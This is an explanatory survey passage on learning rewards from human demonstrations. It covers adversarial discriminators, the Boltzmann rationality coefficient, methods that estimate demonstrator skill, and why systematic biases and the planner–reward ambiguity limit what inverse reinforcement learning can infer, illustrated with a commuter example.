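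In practice, discriminators often fail by finding an easy way to tell the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports that the discriminator can quickly learn to separate the two perfectly. Every attempt by the policy then gets the same low score, so the scores can't guide its improvement. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) also finds that an overly powerful discriminator leads to worse policies. Both papers propose replacements for adversarial training, so the researchers had reason to look for its failures.

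*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) is a benchmark based on a table game in which players use pegs to hit a ball. The expert's actions stayed within about 0.2 metres per second, while the policy's ranged up to 1 metre per second, so the discriminator may have separated them by speed alone. But when the researchers varied only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator's score rose steadily as the peg got closer, which matched a hint that designers had put in the expert's reward. The policy still played poorly, so a discriminator can learn a sensible preference and still be a bad source of reward.

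Developers respond by limiting the discriminator. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines several common measures, including limits on the growth of the network's weights, dropout (randomly switching off some units during training) and label smoothing, which replaces targets of 0 and 1 with 0.1 and 0.9. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which such measures made a substantial difference on harder tasks, though their effect depended on other design choices.

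The type of limit matters as well as its strength. *DecompGAIL* (2025) studied simulated traffic, where a standard discriminator reacted to irrelevant interactions between other vehicles. A gradient penalty, which discourages sharp changes in the discriminator's output, improved the standard method modestly. Restructuring the discriminator to leave out those interactions improved it more. Adding the gradient penalty to the restructured version made the traffic less realistic overall, because the penalty smoothed the reward across the few centimetres that can separate a near miss from a collision.

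Zhou and colleagues prove that penalties can also help. Their method's error has one term that shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, and another that shrinks as 1/K, where K is the number of practice episodes, even when the expert acts randomly. The guarantee applies to the penalised objective, with fixed penalties and a reward class of limited complexity, so it does not contradict the slower rates for ordinary imitation. They also note that their penalty limits the size of the reward but does not necessarily make it smooth.

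### What more data cannot correct

All these guarantees take the process that produced the demonstrations as the target. Dudík and colleagues assume that their bird sightings are independent samples from the distribution they want to estimate, and they set aside the bias from people seeing more birds near roads and towns. A larger survey by the same observers would give a more precise estimate of where people see birds, but it would not correct for where they look. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee holds even if no reward in the class explains the demonstrations, but in that case it covers only fast progress towards the best reward in the class.

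Even unlimited data may leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose we change the commuter's reward function by adding 5 points for entering a bridge and subtracting 5 for leaving it. Every completed trip has the same total as before, so we can't distinguish the new reward from the original, however many routes we record. Belomestny and colleagues choose the compatible reward with the smallest average square. This gives a unique answer, but the choice is a convention that the demonstrations don't support.

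The same limit applies to human error. Suppose the commuter would take the motorway on 70% of days after careful thought, but habit raises this to 80%. After ten trips, a tolerance of one standard error around 80% still includes 70%. After 1,000 trips, the tolerance is only 1.3 percentage points and excludes it. The extra trips improve the model's predictions of the commuter's behaviour, but they also narrow its estimate of the commuter's preferences around the wrong value.

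A tolerance always moves the model towards its default, here an even split, whatever the direction of the bias. Keeping the tolerance at 0.1 would happen to give the right answer in this case, because it lowers the fitted share from 0.8 to 0.7. If the commuter instead preferred the motorway on 90% of days and habit lowered this to 80%, the same tolerance would move the model further from the commuter's preference.

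## How much randomness should be assumed, and in whom?

A commuter who takes the motorway on eight mornings out of ten may care a great deal about the route and choose carelessly, or care only slightly and choose with care. The Boltzmann model expresses this difference with the rationality coefficient β. If r(c) is the reward of option c, the probability of choosing it is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

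where the sum covers every available option c′. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability, and in the limit the model becomes the hard constraint described earlier. A negative β describes someone who favours bad options. The maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues has no β, which amounts to setting β = 1.

### Behaviour fixes only a product

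If the rewards of two routes differ by d, the model gives the better route odds of exp(βd) to 1. The weight of 1.39 that fitted eight motorway trips out of ten is therefore the product βd. A reward difference of 1.39 with β = 1 fits the log as well as a difference of 0.5 with β = 2.77. A longer log makes the estimate of the product more precise but does not separate β from d.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that learners can estimate β only by using a task whose reward the researchers already know, called a calibration reward. Part of the difficulty is that β depends on the unit used to measure reward. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) measures utility in multiples of a fixed number of game tokens, so that β has the same meaning in every game. If β is known, behaviour also reveals the size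 of the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a complete Boltzmann-rational policy then determines the reward except for two kinds of change. One is the kind in the bridge example, where a bonus for entering the bridge cancels a penalty for leaving it. The other shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average.

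Comparing the commuter with a second person can show their relative reliability. Suppose a neighbour takes the motorway on six mornings out of ten, which gives a product of ln 1.5, or 0.41. If both people have the same reward, d cancels, and the commuter is 1.39/0.41, or about 3.4, times as reliable. Ten trips each are too few to estimate this ratio well. It would fall to 1.6 if the neighbour had taken the motorway seven times, and would be infinite if the neighbour had taken it five times.

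### Settling for less than the best

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the exponential form with Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice": they accept an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Jeon and colleagues represent such a person by an average reward that falls short of the best by ε. They then apply the maximum entropy principle with the reward as the only feature, so the constraint becomes

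Σ P(c) r(c) = (best reward) − ε.

The solution again has the exponential form, P(c) ∝ exp(β r(c)), and β is the multiplier on this constraint. Average reward rises steadily with β, so each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. If the motorway is worth 1 more than the local route, the values are:

| Average shortfall ε | Trips by the better route | β |
|---|---|---|
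| 0 | 100% | infinite |
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.94 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0% | minus infinity |

The derivation depends on taking "good enough" to mean good enough on average. A person who accepts anything above a threshold would never choose an option below it and would have no preference among those above it, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person sometimes chooses a terrible option and still prefers the best of several good ones.

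It also doesn't specify what stays constant when the stakes change. Suppose roadworks on the local streets raise the motorway's advantage from 1 to 10. If β stays at 1.39, the commuter takes the worse route about once in a million trips. If the average shortfall stays at 0.2, the commuter takes it on 2% of trips, and β falls to 0.39. The 2023 survey describes another model, in which people follow the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random. With two routes, they take the worse one at least 5% of the time, however high the stakes. This model better describes missing a slip road, which can happen however much the driver wanted to take it.

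### What a wrong β does

A learner that assumes the wrong β misjudges how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose the commuter's true β is 1 and the motorway is worth 1.39 more to them than the local route. Developers who assume β = 2 infer an advantage of only 0.69, and their robot refuses a toll of 1 that the commuter would pay. Developers who assume β = 0.5 infer an advantage of 2.77, and their robot pays a toll of 2 that the commuter would not think worth paying.

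Setting β too high also makes the learner overconfident. Suppose the learner starts with two equally plausible rewards, one that favours the motorway by 1 and one that favours local streets by 1. The commuter prefers the motorway but misses the slip road on the first recorded morning and takes local streets. After that trip, the odds in favour of the wrong reward are e^β to 1, or about 2.7 to 1 if β is 1 and 148 to 1 if β is 5.

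In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that when someone makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes. They therefore advise developers who cannot estimate β accurately to underestimate it rather than overestimate it. This advice suits their experiments because the learner chose among 1,000 fixed candidate rewards, so a low β could make it less certain but could not inflate the reward without limit. If a learner can freely enlarge the reward, assuming too low a β will make it overstate preferences, as in the example with β = 0.5.

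### Fitting β instead of using a default

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who navigated coloured grids and gave three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, choices between two trajectories, and decisions about when to stop a robot. To calibrate the learner, they collected five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. The learner then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

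When the simulated people were very unreliable, the fitted β led to much better behaviour than the common default of β = 1 and did nearly as well as the true β. Fitting also helped when the people were short-sighted or gave too much weight to extreme moments, but not when they were too optimistic. No value of β exactly describes these systematic errors, and a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better.

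The value of β also affects which kind of feedback a robot should ask for. In experiments that treated people as perfectly rational, Jeon and colleagues found that a robot should begin with demonstrations and then fine-tune with comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are unreliable. An erratic demonstration could be any of a huge number of paths, most of which reveal little about the reward, while a comparison can offer two paths that differ in the respect that matters.

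In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made demonstrations difficult by adding slippery controls. They fitted β using four known rewards and tested the learner on a fifth. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations and did no harm with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study is too small to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere, but its result agrees with the simulations.

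Calibrating β is difficult because it requires people to adopt a reward that someone else has chosen. A commuter may drive more carefully in a paid test than on an ordinary morning, which would make the fitted β too high. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining β in practice remains an open problem.

### A skill level for each person

Developers can't calibrate people who recorded their demonstrations years ago, but archives often record who made each one. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use that information to estimate skill. Their method, ILEED, assumes that demonstrator i chooses action a in state s with probability

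ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / (number of actions).

Here π* is the best policy, which is the same for everyone, and ρᵢ(s) is person i's skill in state s, between 0 and 1. A person with skill 0 acts at random. ILEED finds the policy and skill levels that together make the recorded actions most probable. If every skill is 1, ILEED reduces to behaviour cloning. For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, lower skill means a wider spread around the best action.

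The ambiguity between reward and β has a counterpart here. If the best policy always takes the motorway, the commuter's 80% implies a skill of 0.6 and the neighbour's 60% a skill of 0.2. But a best policy that takes the motorway 90% of the time, with skills of 0.75 and 0.25, fits equally well. Beliaev and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by linking skill across states:

ρᵢ(s) = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ),

where f(s) lists how much each ability matters in state s, ωᵢ lists how strong person i is in each ability, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. They prove that ILEED can recover the best policy if it already knows f and the states overlap enough in the abilities they require. In practice it has to learn f from the same demonstrations, so the guarantee does not fully apply.

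In one simulated grid with obstacles, one of ten demonstrators was competent and the other nine acted almost at random. ILEED earned 0.91 out of 1, against 0.18 for behaviour cloning. But behaviour cloning earned only 0.63 even when all ten were competent, so filtering out poor demonstrators does not explain the whole difference.

The gains were smaller with human data. Six people of varying proficiency steered a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of their demonstrations, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, against 61.6% for the strongest form of behaviour cloning. Both methods succeeded 78% of the time when trained on all the demonstrations. In a test on chess endgames, Beliaev and colleagues divided online players into five groups by rating. ILEED was not given the groups' ranking, but its estimates of their skill rose with rating, from 0.921 to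 0.933.

Those experiments used a single skill level per person, because letting skill vary by state brought no improvement. Varying skill by state did help on a sequence of three tasks with three simulated demonstrators, each an expert in one task and almost random in the others. ILEED combined their strengths and scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When all three were experts at every task, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below the best demonstrator's 0.94.

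Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes a similar extension of the Boltzmann model:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) r(s)),

where the sum covers the states along the path. With one demonstrator, the data do not separate β(s) from r(s). A commuter who wanders through an unfamiliar district may be unreliable there, or may not care which street to take. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share a reward but differ in where they are reliable. If residents of the district consistently choose certain streets, their choices show that the streets differ in value. Lerner recovered the correct parameters from simulated agents in a small grid but did not run most of the planned experiments. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a related idea to people's comparisons of language model outputs, by giving less weight to judgements that are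 likely to be biased.

### Separating a wrong goal from random choices

ILEED attributes every departure from the best policy to randomness. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, add a second kind of error, which is pursuing slightly the wrong goal. In their method, IRLEED, the true reward has weights θ, but demonstrator i acts on the weights θ + εᵢ with precision βᵢ. (This εᵢ is an error in the weights, unlike the shortfall ε above.) If actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path y with feature counts f(y) is

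Pᵢ(y) ∝ exp(βᵢ(θ + εᵢ) · f(y)).

Each person's behaviour still determines only the product βᵢ(θ + εᵢ), which is 1.39 for the commuter and 0.41 for the neighbour. They may share a motorway weight of 1 and have precisions of 1.39 and 0.41. Or both may have a precision of 1 and a true weight of 0.90, with the commuter overvaluing the motorway by 0.49 and the neighbour undervaluing it by the same amount.

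IRLEED separates these explanations by penalising large errors εᵢ, which in this case favours the one in which the two differ only in precision. The penalty works only if something also fixes the scale, because halving every θ and εᵢ while doubling every βᵢ would reduce the penalty without changing the fit.

Comparing preferences across several features also helps distinguish lower precision from a different goal. Precision multiplies all of a person's weights by the same number, so a less reliable person with the same goal should show weaker preferences in the same proportions. If the products of precision and weight are 1.4 for motorways and 0.7 for quiet roads for the commuter, and 0.4 and 0.2 for the neighbour, a difference in precision fully explains the gap. If the neighbour's products are instead 0.4 and 1.4, the proportions differ, and IRLEED needs a nonzero εᵢ.

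As in ordinary maximum entropy IRL, the algorithm works from the gap between recorded and predicted feature counts, here a separate gap gᵢ for each person. It adjusts the estimates in these directions:

- εᵢ by βᵢgᵢ, so that the model fits that person better;
- θ by Σ βᵢgᵢ, so that more precise people have more influence on the shared reward;
- βᵢ by (θ + εᵢ) · gᵢ, so that precision rises if the person earned more of the estimated reward than the model predicted.

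Without the penalty, the algorithm could set θ to zero and explain each person's demonstrations entirely by a personal error. Even with the penalty, Beliaev and Pedarsani do not guarantee that IRLEED recovers the true reward. An error that everyone shares would become part of θ.

IRLEED was first tested on demonstrations generated from its own model, with five demonstrators in a grid world. Across 121 combinations of precision and accuracy, its policies earned on average 30.3% more reward than policies from ordinary maximum entropy IRL. The gains were larger when demonstrators acted precisely on the wrong goal. The errors in this test were independent and averaged zero, which is the easiest case for a method that relies on a shared reward.

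In a simulated moon-landing task with three demonstrators who had both faults, offline IRLEED scored 1.34 times as high as the best of them. ILEED scored 0.84 times as high, and the IRL method that IRLEED builds on scored 0.81 times as high. All three methods did about equally well when the demonstrations were good.

The researchers also tested IRLEED on recordings of people playing two Atari games, combined with recordings of a trained program. IRLEED scored 17% higher than its parent method and 41% higher than ILEED. This is weak evidence that IRLEED can detect low skill, because the people had scored higher than the program. The human recordings also differed from the program's in colour and sampling rate, so the result mainly shows that IRLEED tolerates mismatched data. In a simulated hopping task, IRLEED also beat its parent method on a mixture of good, mediocre and very poor demonstrations,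 but it did worse than when it trained on the good data alone.

### Good and bad actions without labels

People's mistakes often follow a pattern. Pan and colleagues therefore assume that every demonstrator mixes the same two policies, one good and one bad. A demonstrator's skill is the share of their actions that come from the good policy. Their method, LEOS-IL, must estimate each person's skill and identify the good actions without labels for either.

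The algorithm relies on skilled people taking good actions more often than unskilled people do. It starts with random guesses about each person's skill and trains a network to predict who performed each recorded action. It combines these predictions with the current skill estimates to estimate the probability that each action is good. It then sets each person's skill to the fraction of their actions with an estimated probability above 0.5, and repeats. If all the skill estimates end up nearly the same, it starts again from new guesses.

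This procedure can divide the actions into two groups but can't determine which group is good, because swapping the labels fits the data equally well. An expert therefore has to judge at least one action. The main experiments used five judgements, but one worked about as well.

In a second stage, a simulated robot practises with the scores as its reward. The algorithm keeps refining the scores by treating the robot's actions as bad and the highest-scoring demonstrated actions as good. It stops relabelling the demonstrations once the labels settle, because a competent robot's actions become hard to distinguish from good ones.

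Pan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, with six simulated demonstrators each. The demonstrators' skill ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in a harder one. The table gives the average reward for two of the robots. Its last column gives the results for GAIL, the adversarial method described earlier, when trained only on the good actions.

| Robot and skill range | LEOS-IL | Best rival without labels | GAIL on good actions only |
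|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, 0.1–0.9 | 6,085 | 1,744 | 5,660 |
| Four-legged, 0.05–0.15 | 5,932 | 1,473 | 5,542 |
| Running, 0.1–0.9 | 8,751 | 4,336 | 9,278 |
| Running, 0.05–0.15 | 7,335 | 3,976 | 9,194 |

With the wide range of skill, the skill estimates were off by less than 0.004 on average. With the narrow range, they were too high by 0.03 to 0.13 but in the correct order. For the four-legged robot, only 52% of the actions that the first stage labelled good were actually good, but the second stage raised this to 98%.

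These results depend partly on information that developers would not normally have. The method has a setting for the share of demonstrated actions to treat as good, and Pan and colleagues used the true share. When the true share was 0.1, a setting of 0.05 worked almost as well, but a setting of 0.2 cut the four-legged robot's reward from 5,932 to 1,757. Developers who have to guess should therefore guess low. The experiments also used simulated demonstrators rather than humans, and these all mixed the same two policies, as the method assumes.

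### When a different taste looks like low skill

All these methods assume that the demonstrators have, or should have, the same reward. Suppose a third commuter likes quiet roads and takes local streets on seven mornings out of ten. The product for the motorway is then −0.85. If the shared reward favours the motorway and β cannot be negative, the best fit for this person is β = 0. ILEED also assigns a skill of 0. Both models treat this commuter's clear preference as random choice, so the robot learns nothing from those trips.

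The poor fit gives some warning, but only in a long log. Over ten trips, a model that predicts 70% local streets makes the record only 2.3 times as probable as a model of random choice does. Over 100 trips with the same split, the ratio is about 3,700.

Whether these methods treat a preference as skill depends on the other drivers in the data. If most of the drivers preferred quiet roads, the same methods would classify those who liked the motorway as unskilled. With LEOS-IL, the two groups of actions might be fast driving and quiet driving, and the expert would then label one of them bad with a single judgement.

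Lerner thinks it is fair to assume a shared reward when researchers have clearly told people what to aim for, which nobody did for the commuters. The assumption is also reasonable for chess, where both players normally want to win.

IRLEED can represent the third commuter's taste through εᵢ, but it treats εᵢ as a mistake about the true reward, so a robot that follows θ will still take the motorway. Developers who want to serve this commuter could use θ + εᵢ instead. The fitted numbers are the same in both cases, so the developers have to decide whether to treat εᵢ as an error or a preference.

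Some research on learning from comparisons assumes that people want different things. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) gives each person a hidden variable that changes the reward. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) reports that a mixture of two models can recover two people's separate preferences even if the data do not record who made each choice. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues that in tasks with a sequence of decisions, a learner needs a complete and coherent reward for each group, and that it loses this by averaging over people.

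Finding that people differ does not explain why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) classes both differing preferences and irrationality as "hidden context", so its framework covers both the careless driver and the driver who prefers quiet roads. Developers need other evidence to tell the two apart. Lerner suggests showing people recordings of one another's attempts and asking which best achieves the goal, since disagreement would cast doubt on a shared reward. Developers could also calibrate by paying the third commuter to reach the office as fast as possible for two weeks. If the commuter then takes the motorway nearly every day, the earlier trips on local streets probably reflected taste. If the choices remain erratic, low skill is the more likely explanation.

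## What if people's errors are systematic?

An error is systematic when it tends to go the same way whenever the same situation arises. Random slips average out with more data, but systematic errors don't, so more data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. If the commuter always left 5 metres too little behind the car in front, developers could add 5 metres back, but few biases are constant. A false belief distorts only the choices that depend on it, and short-sightedness distorts only choices with delayed rewards. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes errors are random cannot determine whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated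 it and wanted to finish even later. Rules of thumb cause similar problems. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine someone who takes a taxi across a city because they consider only walking and taxis, which have worked before, and never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle. A learner that assumes this person weighed every option may conclude that they enjoy taxi rides.

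### When the noise is a school run

Suppose the developers compare the commuter's ten trips with a calendar and find that both local trips fell on the only two days when the commuter had to take a child to school. If the local trips were random slips, they could have fallen on any of 45 pairs of days, so the chance of matching both school days would be 1 in 45.

The developers can also compare two models. One has a single motorway probability p for every morning, and the other has separate probabilities for ordinary days (p) and school days (q). If every value is equally plausible beforehand, the probability of the log under the single-probability model is

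∫ p⁸(1 − p)² dp = 1/495,

and under the model with school days it is

∫ p⁸ dp × ∫ (1 − q)² dq = 1/9 × 1/3 = 1/27.

The log favours the school-run model by about 18 to 1, even though the model's extra probability counts against it. This evidence would be much weaker if the developers had searched through many features for a match. Among 20 irrelevant features that each mark two random days, there is a 36% chance that at least one fits perfectly. The school calendar is a better candidate because the developers had a reason to suspect it before looking.

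Linear slack or an outlier filter could have discarded this information, leaving a robot that drives the child past the school.

Economists often assume that people have reasons for choices that look random. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys a branch of economics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. A person who maximises expected reward generally has one best action in each state, so their behaviour should not look random. Economists explain the apparent randomness by assuming that the person sees part of the state that the researcher does not. If this unseen part adds a bonus or penalty to each option, and these follow an extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities take the same exponential form as in the Boltzmann model.

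An 80% motorway share therefore gives a weight of 1.39 under either explanation, but how well the commuter is doing depends on which explanation is right. The table sets the average value of a local trip at 0.

| Reason for the local trips | Commuter's average reward | Robot that always takes the motorway | Robot that picks at random, 80:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 1.11 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| Unseen bonuses and penalties | 1.61 | 1.39 | 1.11 |

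1.61 is ln(e^1.39 + 1), the average value of the better route to someone who sees both bonuses. A robot that can't see the bonuses does best by taking the motorway every day in both cases. It does better than the commuter by 0.28 per trip if the local trips were slips, but worse by 0.22 if the commuter had reasons for them. In that case, the developers should record the reasons or let the commuter override the route.

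Some reasons for people's choices can be measured. Rawat and Rust describe a route model trained on 110 million Google Maps trips. It captured trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### The same behaviour under opposite goals

Better records help only if the learner can tell goals from errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is never enough to tell them apart.

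Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's reasoning ability, biases and habits. The person's actual policy is π = p(R). They then assume that the learner is given π exactly, for every situation, so observing more behaviour cannot help.

Any pair of planner and reward that produces π fits this evidence perfectly, and such pairs are easy to construct. If the commuter wants quick trips and a child at school, and plans fairly well, these explanations all fit:

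| Reward | Planner | What a robot serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Quick trips and a child at school (R) | Plans fairly well | Take the motorway except on school days |
| The exact opposite (−R) | Plans fairly well for the opposite of its reward | Take slow routes and miss the school |
| Zero everywhere | Follows fixed habits whatever the reward | Anything |
| One point for each action that π takes | Takes the largest immediate reward | Copy the commuter, slips included |

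Every possible reward function fits the human's policy π, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how badly a robot could do under this ambiguity. Whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Applying a planner to a reward takes only a short instruction, so a program for any fitting pair is nearly a program for π. Up to a small constant c,

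K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c.

In the other direction, a short instruction turns a program for π into the explanation by habit alone:

K(habits, 0) ≤ K(π) + c.

The explanation with no reward is therefore at most 2c more complex than the simplest possible explanation. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds only a few symbols, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish R from −R.

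The remaining premise, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture, is that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. The sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, including why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann need this premise to show that a learner would prefer an absurd explanation, but the near tie between R and −R holds without it.

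An explanation's complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew which explanation that was. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting running time, or requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex, and find that neither change rules out absurd explanations. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as reasonable planning, and that it can't get these from observation.

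### Assumptions that break the tie

Fairly modest assumptions can rule out the absurd explanations. Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone could consistently plan to get the opposite of what they want. The researchers therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the developers already know the person's reward in some tasks.

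The researchers tested both on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids. Some planned optimally, and others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, took long detours to avoid it, or misjudged risks. The researchers tested each type with and without random noise. A neural network learned the planner, and they scored each inferred reward by how much true reward a robot could earn by planning with it.

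| Method | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal person | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and reward together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and reward together, without that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, which a test of predictions would not have exposed. When the demonstrator was optimal, the method in that row predicted 72% of actions in grids with rearranged walls. The same method with an optimal starting point predicted only 64%, but the reward it inferred was far more useful.

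Learning the planner also had a drawback, because the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm. When the person was optimal, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward, against about 87% for the learned planners. It also beat them on all five kinds of biased person without random noise, despite wrongly assuming that these people were optimal. But with noise, its score fell as low as 8.7%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from imprecise planning outweighs the benefit of flexibility. The results without noise support this, but most of the noisy cases favour learning. Better planning networks should narrow the gap between learned and exact planners.

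Evidence about goals can also come from outside the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet at poker. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites here, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, someone could read its code to see which calculation it used. This is much harder to do with a human brain, and even with a program the reader has to be sure what its variables represent.

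*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that preferences are easier to identify from more uncertain decisions. It analyses yes-or-no choices made with incomplete information, where a preference is a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. Suppose the commuter leaves early whenever the chance of snow exceeds 20%. At that threshold, 0.2 times the cost of being caught out equals 0.8 times the cost of an unnecessary early start, so being caught out is four times as bad. Choices on mornings with a chance near 20% help locate the threshold, while choices on mornings near 0% or 100% tell us little. The paper also proves that exact preferences can be recoverable even when the person decides suboptimally. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, since the analysis still assumes that the choices reflect such a trade-off.

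People also judge one another's goals every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share normative assumptions, which developers could try to write down.

### Putting a known bias into the model

Temptation is one bias that researchers can write as a formula. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward after a delay of d steps is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the effect. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it costs 1, exercising costs 16 one step later, and the benefit of 30 comes one step after that. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

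−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

But once the person reaches the gym, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

so they go home. A learner that assumes consistent preferences might infer that this person likes owning memberships.

Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive planner, who does not foresee changing their mind, from a sophisticated one, who does. A naive person heading for a vegetarian café may pass a doughnut shop and give in, while a sophisticated person takes a longer route around it. Their program calculates the probability of different combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise, given the person's trips. If someone heads for the café but ends up with doughnuts, the program infers that the person is either very erratic or naive. If they are naive, they must value the café only slightly more than the doughnuts, or they would not have given in.

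In the case with two doughnut trips and one café trip, the program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A model that did not account for temptation inferred the opposite. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. The human judgements are consistent with an even split, so they only weakly support the program's answer. The program's 59% also depends on the prior probability it assigns to random behaviour.

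Even with a correct model of how people discount, IRL may not infer enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. Skalse and Abate prove that it generally can't when people discount non-exponentially. Part of the difficulty is deciding what "optimal" means when someone buys a gym membership intending to exercise but wants to go home once they're at the gym. Developers have to decide which preference the robot should serve.

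Beliefs create another ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe choices as depending on a reward function, beliefs about what each action will lead to, and a discount factor. Suppose the commuter avoids the motorway in the rain because they expect a 40% chance of a 20-minute jam, an average loss of 8 minutes. Another driver correctly expects a 10% chance but dislikes each minute in a jam four times as much. This driver's average loss is also equivalent to 8 minutes (0.1 × 20 × 4), so the two behave alike. A robot using the true 10% chance should take the motorway more readily for the commuter than for the other driver. To tell them apart, the developers could ask each driver how often jams occur, or give both a reliable traffic forecast and see who changes route.

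Cundy and Filan model rules of thumb by letting a person choose among familiar skills, such as "drive to work", as well as single moves. Their program adds up the probabilities of every way those skills could have produced the recorded path. In a simulated taxi task, it inferred the driver's reward accurately where a standard Bayesian method failed. It was also better at predicting the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links between Wikipedia articles. But the number of possible explanations can grow exponentially with the number of places a skill can lead to.

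### Errors that repeat

Developers may know that people repeat their errors without knowing which bias is responsible. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is better. If the reward is already known, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies:

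P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the average total reward of policy π. Past actions then provide evidence about which policy the person is following, including what they will do in similar states.

Suppose there are only two routes, A is worse by 1, and β = 1. The Boltzmann model gives A a probability of 27% every day. In the other model, a policy is a fixed probability x of taking A, and its average reward is −x. If only reward makes some values of x more likely than others, the density of x is proportional to e^(−x), and the probability of A on the first day is 42%. If the person takes A on each of the first four days, the density becomes proportional to x⁴e^(−x), and the probability of A on the fifth day is 81%.

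This change also affects how much we can learn about an unknown reward from repeated choices. Suppose A is equally likely to be better or worse by 1. Under the Boltzmann model, each trip by A multiplies by e the odds that A is better, so four trips raise them to 55 to 1. In the model of whole policies, four trips raise them to only 1.9 to 1. However many times in a row the person takes A, the odds never exceed e to 1, the odds that the Boltzmann model gives after a single trip.

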